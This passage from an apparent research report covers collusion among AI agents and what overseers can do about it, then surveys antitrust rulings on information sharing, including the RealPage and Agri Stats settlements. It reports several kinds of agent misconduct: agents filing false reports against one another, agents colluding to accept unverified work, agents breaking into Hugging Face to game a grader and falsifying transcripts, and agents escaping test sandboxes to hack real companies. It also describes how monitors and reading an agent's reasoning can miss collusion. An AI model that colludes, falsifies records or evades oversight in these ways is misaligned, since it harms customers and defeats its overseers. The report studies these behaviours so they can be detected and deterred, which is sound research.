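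Honest agents also have to be willing to report what they see. *Avalon-M1* (2026) followed agents during training that rewarded them as a group. In one scenario, at least 99% of the agents playing engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report at every stage of training. But reporting fell as training went on, then recovered in one scenario and stayed low in another. The paper suggests this was because the agents gained nothing by reporting and had no proper channel for it, but it doesn't test that explanation. Overseers therefore can't assume that agents who behave well will also report misconduct they see in a log.

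Ozer and colleagues told half of their teams of agents that a human auditor reviewed the team chat. Agents had instructions not to discuss their tasks there, but those who knew about the auditor did so about twice as often as the others. Perhaps some of them were writing for the auditor's benefit.

Reports can also be false. Ye and Steinhardt let agents report one another in three simulated settings. At first, an agent lost its place as soon as it was reported. Half of the agents came from a model the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to these settings. In two of the settings, social media marketing and competing chatbot services, these agents filed many false reports against competitors. Honest agents lost their places nearly as fast as dishonest ones.

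In the third setting, agents shared a lake that overfishing could ruin for everyone. The same badly trained agents mostly told the truth there. They had a reason to, since a neighbour who overfished left less for them. In the marketing setting, by contrast, agents benefited from getting rid of any rival, whether or not it had broken a rule.

Ye and Steinhardt's most reliable remedy gives each agent a reputation, checks reports with a small language model, and counts a report for less if it comes from an agent with a poor record. An agent with v accurate reports and f false ones has the reputation

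(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

where k sets how much each false report costs. Everybody starts at 2/3, which is just enough for one report to trigger a check. With k equal to 3, an agent that has filed five accurate and five false reports falls to 7/53, or about 0.13. It would take six reports from agents like this to trigger a check. The penalty grows with each false report, so an agent can't indefinitely cover its lies by mixing in true reports.

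This method came first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of setting and type of dishonest agent. It still needs an outside judge to check which reports were true, because reputation depends on that check. The simulated agents are also either good or bad, while a real agent might report honestly about everyone except its partners.

### How long a shared violation lasts

Two agents can also read the history of what they have done together. Shi, Zhang and Yang (September 2026) had pairs of agents check each other's work over many rounds, and some pairs came to approve work they had not properly verified. Baltaji and Varshney report that giving agents less of their shared history, or a narrower part of it, reduced collusion.

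Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, used the same game to see what happens once the habit has formed. Each agent checks a piece of code, and its partner must then accept or reject the result. The rules allow an agent to accept only if it has read its partner's complete log. The logs are far too long to send through the channel between the agents, so an agent that follows the rules has to reject every time. But agents earn points for a correct verdict, and the work is usually sound, so accepting usually earns points.

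Shi and colleagues found collusion in 94% of runs across ten models. Cahyono saved the histories of 45 pairs of agents after both agents had accepted unverified work twice, then restarted each pair from that point with one thing changed. The table shows how often both agents kept accepting unverified work.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
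| Reward stops, and agents learn this | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty, with an audit message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, past chat deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agents kept colluding after the reward that had started the habit ended. Wiping both memories always stopped the collusion, but deleting only the chat, the agents' private reflections or the reasons given for past verdicts usually did not. Limiting what agents can see of their history may therefore be better at preventing collusion than at stopping it once it has begun. In a small trial with GPT-6-Luna, agents stopped colluding once the rewarded rounds were no longer in their memory.

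Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a newcomer that had no memory of earlier rounds. With the reward off, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, but the remaining agent still accepted it in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. With the reward on, the newcomer soon learned to accept it too. For two of the three models, collusion returned faster than it developed between two new agents.

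The newcomer's refusals help show whether agents accept a partner's work out of habit or from fear of retaliation. An agent that accepts only from fear should stop when its partner rejects everything anyway. DeepSeek agents kept accepting as before. GPT-6-Luna and Gemini agents accepted less often than they had with their old partners, which could be retaliation or the influence of a partner that followed the rules. Most of the acceptance evidently didn't depend on a threat.

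None of these experiments clearly shows agents punishing one another to keep a shared violation going. The closest evidence is from Ye and Steinhardt, who report rare cases in which badly trained agents threatened competitors or tried to organise others to report them. Outside pricing, the better-documented danger is imitation, which depends little on the monitoring and punishment described in repeated-game theory. Making it harder for agents to identify which agent has broken from the group would therefore do little to stop cheating that spreads by imitation.

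Cahyono's agents were also breaking a rule that made their job impossible. When Cahyono told them that complete logs would now fit through the channel and gave one agent faulty work, the other agent caught the faulty work in 133 of 135 cases, with no penalty or monitor in place.

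## How well overseers can use the record

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done and why. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' hidden message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning.

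METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) identified the agent that set up the main board on 8 July and reconstructed how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, came to use it. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the researchers picked at random, nine had received work from this agent, directly or through others.

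The researchers could also explain the attack. Many of the agents had test problems that were impossible to solve in the required way, so they looked for a way to trick the program they thought would grade them. They seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. Over 90% of the agents already active on the board quickly joined in, although their reasoning showed they knew the attack was outside their task. An investigator who had only a log of actions might have concluded that the agents simply wanted to steal the answers.

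The records had gaps. On their first two visits, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted this in their early reports, and OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set. To check it, the researchers picked 100 random messages and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimate that the final set covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

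Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases the researchers found were small tests, but they couldn't rule out others. Judging by their reasoning, the agents wanted to fool the automated grader, not human investigators. An agent therefore has a reason to tamper with any log it expects to affect its score.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the researchers had AI agents do most of the reading. This used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. The AI readers made mistakes that the researchers didn't catch for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The AI readers also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. METR noticed no lies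 in the AI readers' analysis but isn't confident it would have caught any.

### Records that nobody had read

METR's researchers knew from the start that an attack had happened and roughly when. An overseer often has to discover the misconduct first.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form saying it might have information about one of them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them, and then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) dates Anthropic's call to 7 October, so the tip had been in those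 records for 81 days.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases from the company's tests and internal work, including some in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

More serious incidents went unnoticed for longer. In several tests of Claude's hacking skills, a configuration error connected the model to the internet, although it had been told that it was in a simulation, and it broke into real companies' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents. It didn't find a fourth, which dated from January, until August, in transcripts that the first search had missed.

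Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. At one minute per flagged transcript, a person would have needed more than 75 working years to do the review. Overseers of large numbers of agents will therefore have to rely on AI readers, with the weaknesses METR found in its own AI readers.

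### Acting in time

A pricing agent that resets its price every five minutes would make more than 23,000 price changes in 81 days, and a rival could respond to each within minutes. An overseer that takes that long to respond can't realistically interrupt a collusive pattern before the agents have profited from it.

The overseer can still take the profits away afterwards, and an old log helps because it shows when the pattern began. Each kettle seller earns $500 a day by coordinating and $200 by competing, so 81 days of coordination earn each seller an extra $24,300. A fine has to be at least that large to cancel the gain, and at least twice as large if the overseer finds only half of such patterns.

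An overseer can respond to some kinds of misconduct as fast as the agents act. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that labels actions acceptable or suspicious. It checks for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access, and it blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a human.

This works because a single step can reveal an escape attempt. But Chan and colleagues noted that price collusion may be visible only across several agents' actions. Faster software would shorten the overseer's delay much less in that case, because the overseer would still have to wait for enough prices to accumulate and then decide whether they have an innocent explanation.

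### Screening prices and bids

A statistical screen searches a large set of prices or bids for patterns that are common in cartels. Idowu and colleagues describe how electricity regulators look for prices that bunch together and for several generators holding back capacity at once. In public procurement, investigators have trained software on past cartel cases to recognise firms that take turns winning and unusual distributions of bids. In the Kumatori ring's ordinary auctions, for example, the winner beat the next bid by an average of less than 1% of the maximum price, and the winners rotated.

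Screens take few resources to run and need only prices or bids, which a public record would contain. But even an accurate screen produces many false alarms when collusion is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 markets are collusive, and a screen flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. It will flag 16 collusive markets and 49 innocent ones, so about three out of four alarms are false. Idowu and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to use screens only to choose which markets to investigate more closely.

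AI agents may make false alarms more common. Competing sellers with the same costs already tend to charge similar prices. If they also use the same model with similar instructions, their prices may move together even if the agents can't see each other's prices.

### Testing whether a seller acted in its own interest

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose examining one seller's choices instead of the pattern across the market. Their test uses regret, which is how much more the seller could have earned with different prices, given what its rivals charged. For each price the seller used, the auditor checks whether the seller would have earned more by consistently charging a different price instead.

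For example, a kettle seller that charges $30 every day, as its rival does, might earn $500 a day. If charging $29 would have won it all the customers and earned it $900 a day, its regret is $400 a day. A seller that competes well could have earned little more by charging other prices, so its regret is close to zero. The calculation holds the rival's prices fixed, deliberately ignoring the price war that a cut might have started, because fear of that war is what keeps a colluding seller from cutting.

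The auditor has to estimate how many kettles the seller would have sold at $29. This requires sales data as well as prices, and some past variation in the seller's own prices. There may be too little data to pass or fail a seller that never tried another price. Hartline and colleagues show that a good pricing algorithm can collect enough data to pass.

Sellers can fail the test without colluding. Phi-4 did not retaliate against price cuts, but its near-monopoly price would have left it with regret. The petrol station that couldn't see its rival would fail too. It earned $45 a day at a margin of 12 cents a litre and would have earned about $50.60 at 9 cents, so its regret was about $5.60 a day, even though nobody in the model colludes.

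Whether these count as false alarms depends on what the overseer does next. They would be serious errors if the overseer brought a conspiracy case against the seller, but would matter less if it only required the seller to fix its software, since customers pay too much either way. Forcing price cuts, as Tran and Yu do, can distinguish a rival that punishes the cut from an inept one, but the overseer would need a working copy of the agents and their market, not just a log.

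### Comparing a team with its best result

Neither method suits agents that are supposed to work together, such as a team dividing up programming tasks. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures collusion in such teams by how much it lowers the result the whole team is meant to maximise.

Suppose the best division of the jobs is worth 100 points to the company. Two agents privately agree to keep the easy jobs for themselves, and the result is worth 85, a shortfall of 15 points. Nakamura and colleagues count a group as collusive if its choices cause a shortfall of at least some chosen size.

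A shortfall can also be accidental, because language models choose somewhat randomly and often miss the best division. Nakamura and colleagues therefore suggest comparing a team's score with what it normally achieves, rather than with a perfect score. If honest teams usually score between 80 and 95, a score of 85 isn't evidence that the shortfall was deliberate. The method also requires an agreed measure of the team's success. Competing sellers have no shared goal to measure, so overseers can't apply the method to them directly.

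Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models by giving pairs of agents a private channel. Most of the models showed some tendency to collude in the channel without being told to. But the agents' actions often didn't match their messages, and agents that had written plans to collude frequently chose harmless actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". An overseer who read only the messages would have raised false alarms about these agents.

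Messages can also be ambiguous. Nakamura and colleagues print one in which an agent uses the private channel to claim a job and suggest that its partner take another, to avoid duplicating work. A good teammate might write the same thing in public.

### Reading the agents' reasoning

An agent's written reasoning helped METR explain why agents attacked Hugging Face. Such reasoning is less dependable for detecting price collusion. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) had nine models set prices for 300 rounds in markets with two or three sellers. For the two-seller markets, they used another model to extract what each agent said was influencing its prices, sales and profit, and compared this with the influences that statistical tests found.

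The table shows the four models that earned more than competing sellers would, and one that did not. Collusion is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. A match of 1 means the agent's stated causes agreed completely with those the tests found.

| Model | Collusion, two sellers | Collusion, three sellers | Match between stated and actual causes, two sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
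| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 | 0.86 |

Overseers would choose poorly if they investigated only agents whose reasoning doesn't fit their behaviour. Across nine models, Lee and Park found no significant relationship between collusion and how well a model's reasoning matched its behaviour. GPT-5 had the best match and still earned well above the competitive profit.

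Lee and Park conclude that reading agents' reasoning can't be the only safeguard, which is narrower than their subtitle's claim that it "cannot detect collusion". The Claude models said they intended to cooperate and then priced accordingly, and Lee and Park accept that a regulator could have identified the coordination from this reasoning alone. Mistral 7B is a better example of reasoning that gives no warning, since it earned slightly more than the competitive profit without using any cooperative language. But Lee and Park never forced an agent to cut its price, so some of these high profits may not have come from coordination.

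*Position* (2026), a conference paper that argues for certifying pricing agents before they enter a market, reports stronger evidence against relying on written reasoning. The researchers altered the internal workings of a small DeepSeek model to make it price more or less aggressively. Its profits ranged from almost exactly the competitive level to 78% of the way from there to the monopoly level. Another model read the agent's reasoning to judge whether it was colluding. It put the probability between 32% and 34% across that whole range, and six other models did no better.

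This shows that prices can change a great deal while the reasoning looks the same, but it doesn't show how often that happens in unaltered agents. Both papers conclude that overseers should look mainly at what agents charge.

### Telling agents that someone is watching

A record might also deter agents that know about it. *Position* tested this by telling pairs of agents, all running the same small DeepSeek model, that their behaviour, their thoughts or both would be monitored. The competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price $1.92. Each figure is an average of 20 runs.

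| Instruction or change | Average price | Profit (0 = competitive, 1 = monopoly) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 |
| Same, behaviour monitored | $1.62 | 0.28 |
| Same, thoughts monitored | $1.72 | 0.44 |
| Same, both monitored | $1.57 | 0.28 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 |
| Maximise profit, with fines from another agent | $1.64 | 0.39 |

The announcements mostly made little difference. Profits fell when the agents heard that someone would monitor their behaviour, but the margins of error overlap. Hearing that someone would monitor only their thoughts had no visible effect, but it significantly increased collusion in one variation, where the instructions hinted at collusion.

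Nothing happened to agents that ignored these announcements, so the experiment provides little evidence about monitoring with consequences. The fines didn't help much either, but they were usually only a few percent of profits, while the agents were earning about 23% more than they would have under competition. Under repeated-game theory, fines of that size should not change much, and Garra got much lower prices by charging agents the expected damages.

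When the agents were told to avoid collusion, their profit above the competitive level fell by more than half, so an overseer relying on that figure would have wrongly judged the instruction a success. The prices customers paid rose almost to the monopoly level. Profit fell because the agents had become worse at pricing, not because they had started competing. GPT-5.4 responded better to such instructions, so this may be a weakness of small models.

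### What publication adds

Many benefits of outside scrutiny don't require a public log. METR's researchers worked from private records, and their criticism led OpenAI to supply better ones. Anthropic found its January incident while assembling transcripts for METR, before anyone at METR had read them.

Disclosing an incident can also help other overseers, even if the log stays private. Android Authority reports that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, Anthropic began searching its own test records and found incidents going back to April.

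Invited investigators are less useful as a check on the overseer. OpenAI set the dates that METR's researchers could investigate, and the agreed questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. But METR also says its wish to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about the text.

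METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. It has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR also wants investigators to be able to run the models and examine their training data, neither of which they could do with logs alone.

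Anyone can read a public record without permission, but how much this helps depends on what the record contains. Economists could analyse 1.6 million petrol prices from Perth without asking any company. Few newspapers or universities could afford to study agents' transcripts at $300 each, and fewer still could check the results from the AI models they used to read them. Publication therefore adds the most scrutiny when the record is simple, but simple price records are also the easiest for rival agents to use.

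Customers and victims could complain if they knew what an agent had done to them. Fortune (2026) reports that none of the organisations affected in Anthropic's hacking incidents had noticed the intrusions before they were told. The Philadelphia police had a copy of the false tip, but apparently no sign that an AI had sent it. An identifier attached to the form, like those Chan and colleagues propose, would have helped the police more than a public log that they had no reason to search.

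Rivals watch a market more closely than customers do, but they have little reason to complain about high prices. When Coles's margins rose in Melbourne, its competitors' profits rose by far more than its own. Rivals have more reason to report a seller that undercuts them, or to invent an offence, as badly trained agents did in two of Ye and Steinhardt's simulations. An overseer who invites complaints from competing agents will therefore need to check them, and private access to full logs would make that easier.

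Publishing an agent's actions in detail can also harm those it has already wronged. Anthropic didn't name the affected organisations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A public log of the same actions could have shown other attackers where those weaknesses were.

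## What courts and regulators have decided about information sharing

For more than a century, courts have decided what information competitors may share. In the United States, most of these cases come under Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that restrain trade. Agreements to fix prices are illegal whatever their effect, but agreements to exchange information may be legal, so judges examine the information and the market to decide whether sharing is likely to weaken competition.

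Courts hear only the disputes that somebody brings, however, and a settlement ends a case before anyone has to prove that prices rose.

### Two timber associations

In *American Column & Lumber Co. v. United States* (1921), the US Supreme Court considered an "Open Competition Plan" run by an association of hardwood producers. The 365 participants made about a third of the country's hardwood. They reported their stocks, their production and every sale, including the price and the buyer's name, and said where they thought the market was heading. The association compiled the reports and sent them to members, with letters from its manager of statistics warning against overproduction.

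The Court ruled the plan illegal by six votes to three. The association had compared the plan to the price reports of a stock exchange. The majority rejected the comparison because the association's reports went only to sellers, while an exchange's reports also reach buyers, and because an exchange doesn't employ an expert to urge everyone to act together.

Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, pointing out that the association sent a copy of every report to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and that customers could attend its meetings. The majority still thought the plan harmful because of what it encouraged sellers to do. Hardwood prices had risen steeply in 1919, but demand was strong after the war, so the increase doesn't show how much the plan contributed.

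Four years later, the Court allowed a similar scheme. According to Quimbee's *Maple Flooring Manufacturers Association v. United States*, a summary for law students, the association's 22 members made 70% of the country's wood flooring. They received average costs and a booklet of freight rates from Cadillac, Michigan, to between 5,000 and 6,000 destinations. A member could add the average cost, the freight charge and a standard markup, and arrive at the same delivered price as its rivals.

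In *Maple Flooring Manufacturers' Association v. United States* (1925), the government argued that the association's members shared information in order to restrain competition. The Court found no evidence of a present agreement or purpose to do so. The members' statistics covered past sales, and by the time of the case they no longer identified individual firms. Trade journals that most flooring buyers read also published the statistics.

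The Court ruled for the 22 flooring makers, who had most of their market, and against the 365 firms with a third of theirs, even though the smaller group could coordinate more easily. The flooring makers won because their record was less detailed, their customers could read it, and nobody was found to be telling members what to do with it.

### Telephone calls about prices

*United States v. Container Corporation* (1969) concerned 18 makers of cardboard boxes that supplied about 90% of the market in the southeastern United States. The firms asked each other what they were charging particular customers, and a rival usually answered because it expected the same favour in return. These requests were irregular, and the firms had not agreed to charge any particular price.

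The Supreme Court ruled the exchange illegal. A few sellers dominated the market, their boxes were very similar, and buyers chose mainly on price. A seller that knew its rival's current price would usually match it rather than undercut it, so the calls kept prices within a narrow range. The calls also made it harder for a customer to get a discount by inventing a better offer from another seller.

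The evidence of harm was weak. Prices had been falling gradually, and the number of box makers in the region had grown from 30 to 51 in eight years. Three justices dissented, partly because they did not think the government had shown an effect on prices. The majority inferred the effect from the market's structure and the kind of information exchanged.

*United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) made the law on information sharing more cautious. Plasterboard makers had called each other to verify the prices they were offering customers, and the government prosecuted them criminally. They replied that another law required the calls. Under that law, a seller could defend a discount to one customer by showing that it matched a rival's offer, so the seller needed to check that the offer was real.

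The Supreme Court rejected this excuse but agreed with a lower court that the convictions could not stand, because a criminal conviction required proof of intent. It also said that exchanging prices is not automatically illegal, since it can sometimes make a market more competitive. Judges must consider the structure of the industry and the nature of the information, and exchanges of current prices are the most dangerous to competition.

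### The factors in Todd v. Exxon

In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court turned these considerations into something close to a checklist. An employee alleged that 14 oil and petrochemical companies had shared information about what they paid certain staff. A lower court dismissed the claim, but the appeals court reinstated it, according to *Revisiting Information Sharing in the Wake of Agri Stats and RealPage* (Danks, O'Toole and Stephen, 2026). The appeals court did not decide whether the companies had held down pay.

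The court first asked whether companies could coordinate in that market, then looked at the information they shared. Current figures are more worrying than old ones, because a company can respond to them before the situation changes. Figures for named firms or individual transactions are more worrying than industry averages, because they can reveal which company has stopped coordinating. The court also counted it against the oil companies that they met to discuss the data.

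The other factor was whether the information was public. The companies could see what their rivals paid, but their employees could not. If employees had had the same figures, they could have used them to ask for a raise or find a better employer. The court regarded publication as one of the main ways an exchange of information can help competition.

These factors closely match the choices in a disclosure regime. But the court gave no weights or thresholds, so the factors can't settle cases where they conflict, such as a public log that is recent and detailed.

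### Europe's stricter rules on future plans

European Union law also forbids "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation, even without a full agreement. In the leading case on records, eight manufacturers with nearly 90% of the UK tractor market shared data from the forms that dealers filed with the government to register new tractors. The data included no prices, but each manufacturer could see how many tractors every rival had sold, by model and by small area.

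The European Commission banned the exchange in 1992, and the EU's courts upheld the ban. The courts accepted that transparency between sellers can increase competition in a market with many of them. But they reasoned that with so few sellers in this market, the exchange let each manufacturer see at once where a rival was gaining sales and respond, while customers and outside suppliers did not get the data. The Commission didn't object to sharing industry totals or figures for individual firms that were more than a year old.

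The tractor manufacturers lost because of the information exchange's likely effects, given the market and the detail of the data, without proof that prices had risen. Repeated-game theory supports the same concern, because a record of each firm's sales by area is very good evidence of which firms have deviated from a collusive arrangement.

*T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009) involved a much smaller exchange. Representatives of the five Dutch mobile phone operators met once, in June 2001, and discussed cutting the commissions they paid to dealers. The EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough for firms to coordinate. If firms learn what their rivals intend to do and stay in the market, judges may presume that they take this information into account.

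In *Banco BPN* (2024), the Court of Justice held that sharing confidential information about future terms can be illegal even if the companies have no other agreement and there is no proof that customers paid more. For more than ten years, 14 banks in Portugal had told each other the terms of their loans, including the interest margins they planned to charge, and how much each had lent in the previous month.

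Freitag and colleagues' laboratory results support this special treatment of future plans, which for AI agents would cover written plans and reasoning.

Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, information counts as "genuinely public" only if customers, rivals and outsiders can obtain it about equally easily and cheaply. The Commission has illustrated this with petrol companies that telephone each other about prices already on display at their stations. Those prices aren't genuinely public, because anyone else would have to drive around the country to collect them.

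This test is more useful than asking whether somebody could, in principle, look the information up. Walmart's automatic notices to sellers would probably fail it, even though shoppers can look up each price. An agent's log could also fail if it were open to everyone but only rival agents had the software to read it.

### RealPage and the rents of competing landlords

Recent American cases have moved from meetings and telephone calls to companies that collect data from competitors. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the software used confidential data from competing landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and expected vacancies. The department alleged that landlords who used it were in effect agreeing to share this data and align how they set rents.

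It also objected to features of the software, such as "guardrails" that overrode the model's ordinary recommendations in ways that tended to raise rents.

RealPage settled the Justice Department's antitrust suit in November 2025 without paying a penalty or admitting wrongdoing (The Real Deal, *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit*, 2025). A judge has since approved the settlement (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026).

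Under the settlement, when RealPage's software recommends a rent, it may use the landlord's own data and public data but, with narrow exceptions, no confidential data from competing properties. RealPage can train its models on competitors' confidential data only if the data is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from a lease still in force. Most American leases last 12 months, so a shorter delay would often have revealed rents that tenants were still paying.

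The existing models also can't distinguish between areas smaller than a state, and future models trained on confidential data can't distinguish between any areas within the country. A model could therefore learn from old leases how renters generally respond to higher rents, but not what the building across the street is charging.

For AI agents, the exception for public data may matter more than these limits. The definition of public data in a related Justice Department filing includes an asking rent that a landlord would give to any prospective renter. Data sold by subscription can still be public. An agent that checks every advertised rent in a city each morning would therefore be using public data.

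RealPage maintains that confidential data kept rents down. It told National Mortgage Professional, in *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* (2025), that tenants typically pay less than the advertised rent. If so, software that uses only advertised rents will overestimate what competitors charge. The argument is plausible, but RealPage has an interest in making it, and no court will test it in the government's case against the company because that case settled.

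### Agri Stats and the meat processors

Agri Stats, a company in Indiana, collected data directly from meat processors' accounting systems, checked it, and sent the processors reports comparing them with one another. The participating processors accounted for more than 90% of US sales of chicken and turkey and 80% of pork, according to *Attorney General Ellison resolves antitrust lawsuit with Agri Stats* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

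The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) describes how the price reports worked. They showed a processor how its price for a particular cut compared with the national average, where it ranked among its competitors (fifth out of six, for example), and how much more it would earn by charging the average. If a processor sold a million pounds of chicken breast at $2.00 a pound and the average was $2.10, the report would show that it could earn $100,000 more. A low ranking would also show that a customer who refused to pay more had few cheaper suppliers to turn to.

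This can raise prices without any threat of punishment, because each processor only has to use the report to find which of its own products are cheap. The department is more broadly concerned about "market observability", meaning how well firms can see one another's choices. It thinks greater observability can weaken competition whether or not firms collude.

The reports also ranked processors by profit margin, and some companies based executives' bonuses on the ranking. In Huck and colleagues' experiment, players saw total profits, which gave them a reason to copy the seller with the largest output. A ranking by margin per pound gives no such reason, because a processor moves up by charging more or spending less, not by selling more.

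The complaint, which the Federal Register published in *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), also alleges that processors used the reports to monitor each other's production. In 2009 the head of Sanderson Farms told investors that it made no sense to expand, because information from Agri Stats showed that nobody else was going to. Agri Stats removed some names from its reports, but according to Danks and colleagues, the complaint alleges that processors routinely worked out which competitor each figure belonged to.

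Agri Stats denies wrongdoing. It argued in court that its reports did not disclose actual prices and that such comparisons help companies become more efficient (WilmerHale, *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation*). Its president also said the reports had helped chicken producers expand production (Farm Policy News, *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing*, 2026). The judge refused to decide the case without a trial, and the two sides settled in May 2026, shortly before the trial was due to begin.

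### What the price estimates can show

The government hired the economist Marc Rysman to estimate how the reports affected prices. He compared prices before and after Agri Stats suspended its pork and turkey reports in 2019 because of private lawsuits. Rysman found that pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6%, after accounting for other influences. Bacon prices rose by more than 20% when Agri Stats began a bacon report and fell by about 8.6% when the report ended.

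In the chicken market, where the reports continued, Rysman looked at how processors used them. A price that is unusually high or low by chance should tend to move back towards the average from either direction. But processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price that the report showed as low as to cut one that it showed as high.

This is some of the most direct evidence about what sellers do with a detailed private record. But it comes from one side of a lawsuit, and nobody cross-examined Rysman on it at a trial. "Up to" means some of the estimates were smaller. The pork and turkey reports stopped a few months before the pandemic disrupted meat plants and restaurants, and the lawsuits that led Agri Stats to suspend them may have made processors more careful in other ways. The bacon result is stronger evidence because prices moved in the expected direction both when the reports began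 and when they ended.

### The new limits on age and detail

The settlement ends the price reports. Agri Stats may still report costs and production, but only as averages for the industry or for a quarter of it, without naming or ranking the participants. The data must be at least 45 days old on average, and at least 90 days old if it reflects a decision about how much to produce.

For many years, American companies relied on official "safety zones" with similar conditions. The Justice Department withdrew them in February 2023, and the FTC later did the same. In December 2024, the two agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The table compares the main terms and omits minor exceptions.

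| | Withdrawn safety zone | RealPage settlement | Agri Stats settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum age of data | more than 3 months | 12 months, for training only | 45 days on average, 90 for production decisions |
| Contributors to each figure | at least 5, none above 25% | no equivalent rule | usually at least 3, none above 70% |
| Rivals' confidential prices | allowed if old and combined | banned when recommending rents | banned |
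| Customers must have access | no | no | yes, for most reports |

Arnold & Porter's *Crying Fowl* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the Agri Stats terms are in some ways looser than the old rules. For example, they allow one firm to supply 70% of a figure. Suppose firms A, B and C supply 70%, 20% and 10% of the data behind an average cost of 52 cents a pound. B knows that its own cost is 50 cents and guesses that C's is between 40 and 60, so it can calculate that A's is between 51.4 and 54.3 cents. If five firms had contributed and none had supplied more than 25%, B could have learned almost nothing about A's cost from the average.

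The settlement makes this calculation harder by hiding how many firms contributed and which ones. But large processors know their industry well, and Agri Stats' earlier attempts to anonymize its data evidently failed.

The 45-day delay probably does less to prevent coordination than the rules on detail do. Patient sellers could still punish a deviation that they learned about six weeks late. The delay does make the figures less useful in this week's negotiations with a supermarket, but how much less depends on the industry. The Justice Department points out that data several months old may still be current where companies renew their contracts only once or twice a year.

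The Justice Department and the FTC have not yet replaced the old thresholds. They opened a public inquiry on 23 February 2026 to help them write new guidance, but had not issued any by July. The department has argued in private lawsuits that sharing even combined, anonymous data can be illegal. Reuters' *Recent DOJ settlements, statements provide guidance to manage information sharing antitrust risk* (2026) describes the law as unsettled, because neither the RealPage case nor the Agri Stats case went to trial and some courts have rejected similar claims for lack of detail.

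The Agri Stats settlement also needs a judge's approval. The public had 60 days from 5 June 2026 to comment, and no approval had been reported by early December. An order of 18 May requires Agri Stats to follow the terms in the meantime. In September, judges approved two private settlements with the company, one with consumers who bought chicken and one with companies that bought pork directly, as Vickers reported in *US judge approves Agri Stats settlement, finds value in behavioral changes* (2026) and *Agri Stats settlement ends direct purchasers' US pork price-fixing claims* (2026). Some of the allegations may still reach trial. Law360's *Tyson Must Face Turkey Buyers' Claims In Price-Fixing Suit* reports that a judge let turkey buyers take some claims against Tyson and another company to trial, but ruled for other defendants.

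### Letting customers read the reports

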